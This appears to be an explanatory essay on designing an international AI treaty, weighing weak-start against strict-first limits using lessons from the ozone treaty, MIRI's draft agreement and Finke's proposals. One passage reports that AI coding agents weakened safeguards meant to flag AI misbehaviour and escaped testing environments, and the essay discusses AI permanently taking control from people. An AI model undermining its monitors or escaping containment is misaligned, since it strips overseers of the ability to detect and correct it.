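Governments would have strong leverage over most non-members, though less over China, because frontier AI needs thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. Several works in Hatz's review compare these chips to the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track. Hatz also reports the objection that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, which many countries also say about nuclear rules. Boudreaux and colleagues point out that rivals can't be expected to see a plan as fair if it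 locks in one country's lead.

Some people inside AI companies want tighter rules. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Finke adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their companies would benefit from a rule that stopped competitors from overtaking them while they slowed down. DuPont's benefit was more certain because it could sell the replacement for CFCs, and no AI company has an equally clear way to profit from a cap on its best product.

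The ozone negotiators' position improved with time, as substitutes got cheaper and the evidence got stronger. But AI negotiators' two best advantages, the small number of producers and the control of chips, are likely to weaken as algorithms improve and chips spread.

### What five years would mean for AI

It took five years to get from the first CFC cuts to the first rules under which the damage was projected to decline, as NOAA's *20 Questions* shows. According to an older edition of the guide, the 1987 rules alone would have delayed high chlorine levels by a decade or more. That delay was longer than governments needed to strengthen the rules, which helps explain why five years was soon enough.

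A weak AI agreement would not necessarily slow AI development. Registering and auditing a training run doesn't delay the next one unless the auditors can stop it. Governments might therefore have to negotiate stricter rules while AI improved at nearly its usual pace.

That pace is fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the increase might not reflect better models. The two measurements were seven months apart, which is less than the eight months the London adjustments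 took to become binding.

The original METR chart showed AI time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The average from 2019 to 2025 was slower, at roughly one doubling every seven months. The table applies both rates to periods from the ozone treaty's history.

| Period | What happened with ozone | Growth at one doubling in 4 months | Growth at one doubling in 7 months |
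|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | The London adjustments became binding | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 18 months | Governments turned an expert report into a binding limit | 23 times | 6 times |
| 5 years | The rules became strict enough for chlorine to fall | 33,000 times | 380 times |

The last row is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether either trend will last that long. Even one-year forecasts have gone wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. By early March METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the January forecast was much too low. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough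 to test the model properly.

AI improves more slowly at tasks where nobody can check an answer automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research direction needs that kind of judgement, so this weakness could hold AI research back even if agents wrote all the code. METR estimated that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, much less than the growth in time horizons might suggest. But if the whole field sped up by that much, five years' worth of progress would take two and a half.

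At this speed, the start-weak strategy can work only if governments change the rules within months. The three-month procedure described earlier might keep up for a while, but a process as slow as the London Amendment, which took effect nearly three years after the expert reports, almost certainly wouldn't.

### Harm that people can undo and harm that they can't

AI could destabilize economies, help criminals carry out cyberattacks or help someone develop a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even the worst of these. They regard AI systems capable of permanently taking control from people as a different kind of risk, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. This difference matters a great deal for the choice between a weak and a strict agreement.

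A weak start suits harm that builds up gradually. Governments can see job losses and fraud while they are still limited, and respond. AI incidents can also act as warnings, as the ozone findings of 1988 did. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, and in November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes. By OpenAI's count, the time its staff spent on safety rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of an incident in July.

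However, warnings may not come in time. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled before anyone saw an effect on ozone, though the ozone layer can at least recover from the damage.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on how long the rules stay weak. If each year under weak rules carries a chance h of an irreversible disaster, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If h is 1%, five years of weak rules carry a risk of about 5%. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and doubles each year as AI becomes more capable, the total is 3% over the first two years and 28% over all five. On these invented numbers, most of the danger comes from failing to tighten the rules after the second year.

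The experts disagree most about h. Someone who thinks it is close to zero can accept a decade of weak rules, but even two years is too long for someone who thinks the next generation of models might cause a disaster.

Some steps also can't be reversed, even if they do little harm at first. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy. Scher and colleagues point out that governments can prevent a dangerous model by controlling training, but once the model exists they must also control every computer that could run it. Dangerous models would accumulate while the rules were weak, as CFCs did in the air, but the models wouldn't decay.

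### Two proposals that start strict

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft agreement. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join in response to both benefits and pressure.

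The limits are very tight. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone who used more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. Owners of chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep those clusters in facilities open to inspectors.

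Members would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, which is probably the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this but think it necessary, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Without the ban, the strict limit would become a weak one. After five years, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start, or 243 times as many.

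Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. By the time of a later pause, chips will also have more owners, and some governments may have built secret data centres. They accept that their own plan has serious drawbacks. People would lose useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and a government could abuse the surveillance powers.

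MIRI also rejects starting with smaller steps. In a footnote to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it advises against measures that merely keep a later shutdown possible, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Yet Scher and colleagues include an appendix in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration, then add hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. They call this hypothetical and don't recommend it, but they note that past arms control developed in much the same way.

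Finke starts from a similar cap on compute and asks when governments should raise it. Finke found that none of the arms control treaties, the Paris Agreement or the ozone treaties sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mostly cover members that want to leave early. A strict-first AI agreement would need criteria for when to end.

The next table gives Finke's ratings of four possible conditions for raising the limit, with the main weakness of each.

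| Condition | How well it tracks the risk | How easily governments can verify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to rush ahead when the limit ends |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident, and a safe record under limits doesn't prove safety without them |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose membership is required could block the change by refusing to join |
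| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts haven't agreed how much progress is enough |

The last condition is hard to write because safety tests can miss weaknesses. In one study that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the paid testers' results would have raised the limit too early.

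Finke therefore suggests postponing the decision. The Vienna Convention put research first and left limits for later. Finke would reverse that order for AI, which develops fast and exponentially, while ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. Governments would accept the limits at once and create an organization to propose the conditions for relaxing them. The agreement would last five years. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice, a period based on the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data centre.

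Under this plan, if governments can't agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the limits by two years or let them end. This is a weakness, because a government that wanted to be free of the limits could refuse to agree. Harstad's theory favours the opposite, a tight default. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, and amending it would take a consensus of its executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could keep the limits in place long after the other thought them unnecessary.

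### Whether strict limits are attainable and would end on time

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. Governments have occasionally accepted strict limits at the start. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to scrap warships listed by name. But they knew exactly which ships they were giving up, and the limits lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

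Some supporters of an AI treaty think a shared aim matters more at this stage than the details. Governments agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war long before they agreed how, and then negotiated over testing, proliferation and missiles one treaty at a time. The pandemic treaty is a warning, because governments began work on it in 2021 with very different ideas of its purpose, and the text they adopted in 2025 leaves each country in charge of its own health policy. On this view, a promise not to build superintelligence until it is safe would be a better start than a detailed draft or a set of general principles.

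A shared aim may not be enough, though. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to abolish atomic weapons, but they never agreed on the order of steps. The Americans wanted international control in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first.

Strict limits can also outlast their original reason. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists later developed a method for setting catch limits that would not endanger a population, and members accepted it in 1994. But they have never lifted the ban, which would take a three-quarters majority, and Japan left in 2019. Many members now oppose whaling for reasons other than the risk of extinction, so they would not call the ban outdated. An AI limit could gain new purposes in the same way,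 such as protecting jobs or the market position of existing companies.

Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is a more encouraging example. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some of these experiments. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the risks came to look smaller than scientists had feared. This was much easier than relaxing a treaty, because one agency could change the rules without a rival country's consent.

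### Combining a weak start with a strict default

Governments could begin with modest rules that automatically become strict unless members vote to prevent it. An agreement might require only registration in its first year and outside audits in its second, then cap the size of training runs in its third. At first, it would be as easy to comply with as an ordinary weak agreement, but the later stages would not depend on another successful negotiation.

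The voting rule can reverse the outcome. Suppose eight of the 20 member governments want the cap and 12 don't. If adopting the cap requires a two-thirds majority, it fails, because eight votes are fewer than the 14 required. If blocking the cap requires two-thirds, it goes ahead, because the 12 opponents also fall short of 14.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a clause of this kind. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China objected but couldn't prevent their return, and they refused to recognize it.

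An automatic clause has two drawbacks for AI. Governments that oppose the strict stage may refuse to sign because they know it is coming. And the 12 governments in the example could leave instead of accepting the cap. If the United States or China were among those that left, the agreement would lose most of its value. The clause would help much more with reluctant smaller countries than with either superpower.

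Governments could also let officials change the rules first and hold a vote afterwards. Under MIRI's annotated draft, the head of the treaty's agency could change the compute limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could change such details subject to the council's veto. If the council were divided, a new limit would expire under the annotated draft but could stay in force under Scher and colleagues' version.

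Governments could also be strict only about steps that nobody can reverse. They might ban the release of weights for models that failed agreed safety tests, and require owners to declare large clusters of chips, while asking for little more than reports about everything else. Chip declarations fit a weak start particularly well because they would cost companies little and forbid no research. Scher and colleagues list tracking chips among the steps that governments could take today. Declarations would also let inspectors enforce a strict limit later, which will be much harder if chips have already spread to unrecorded places.
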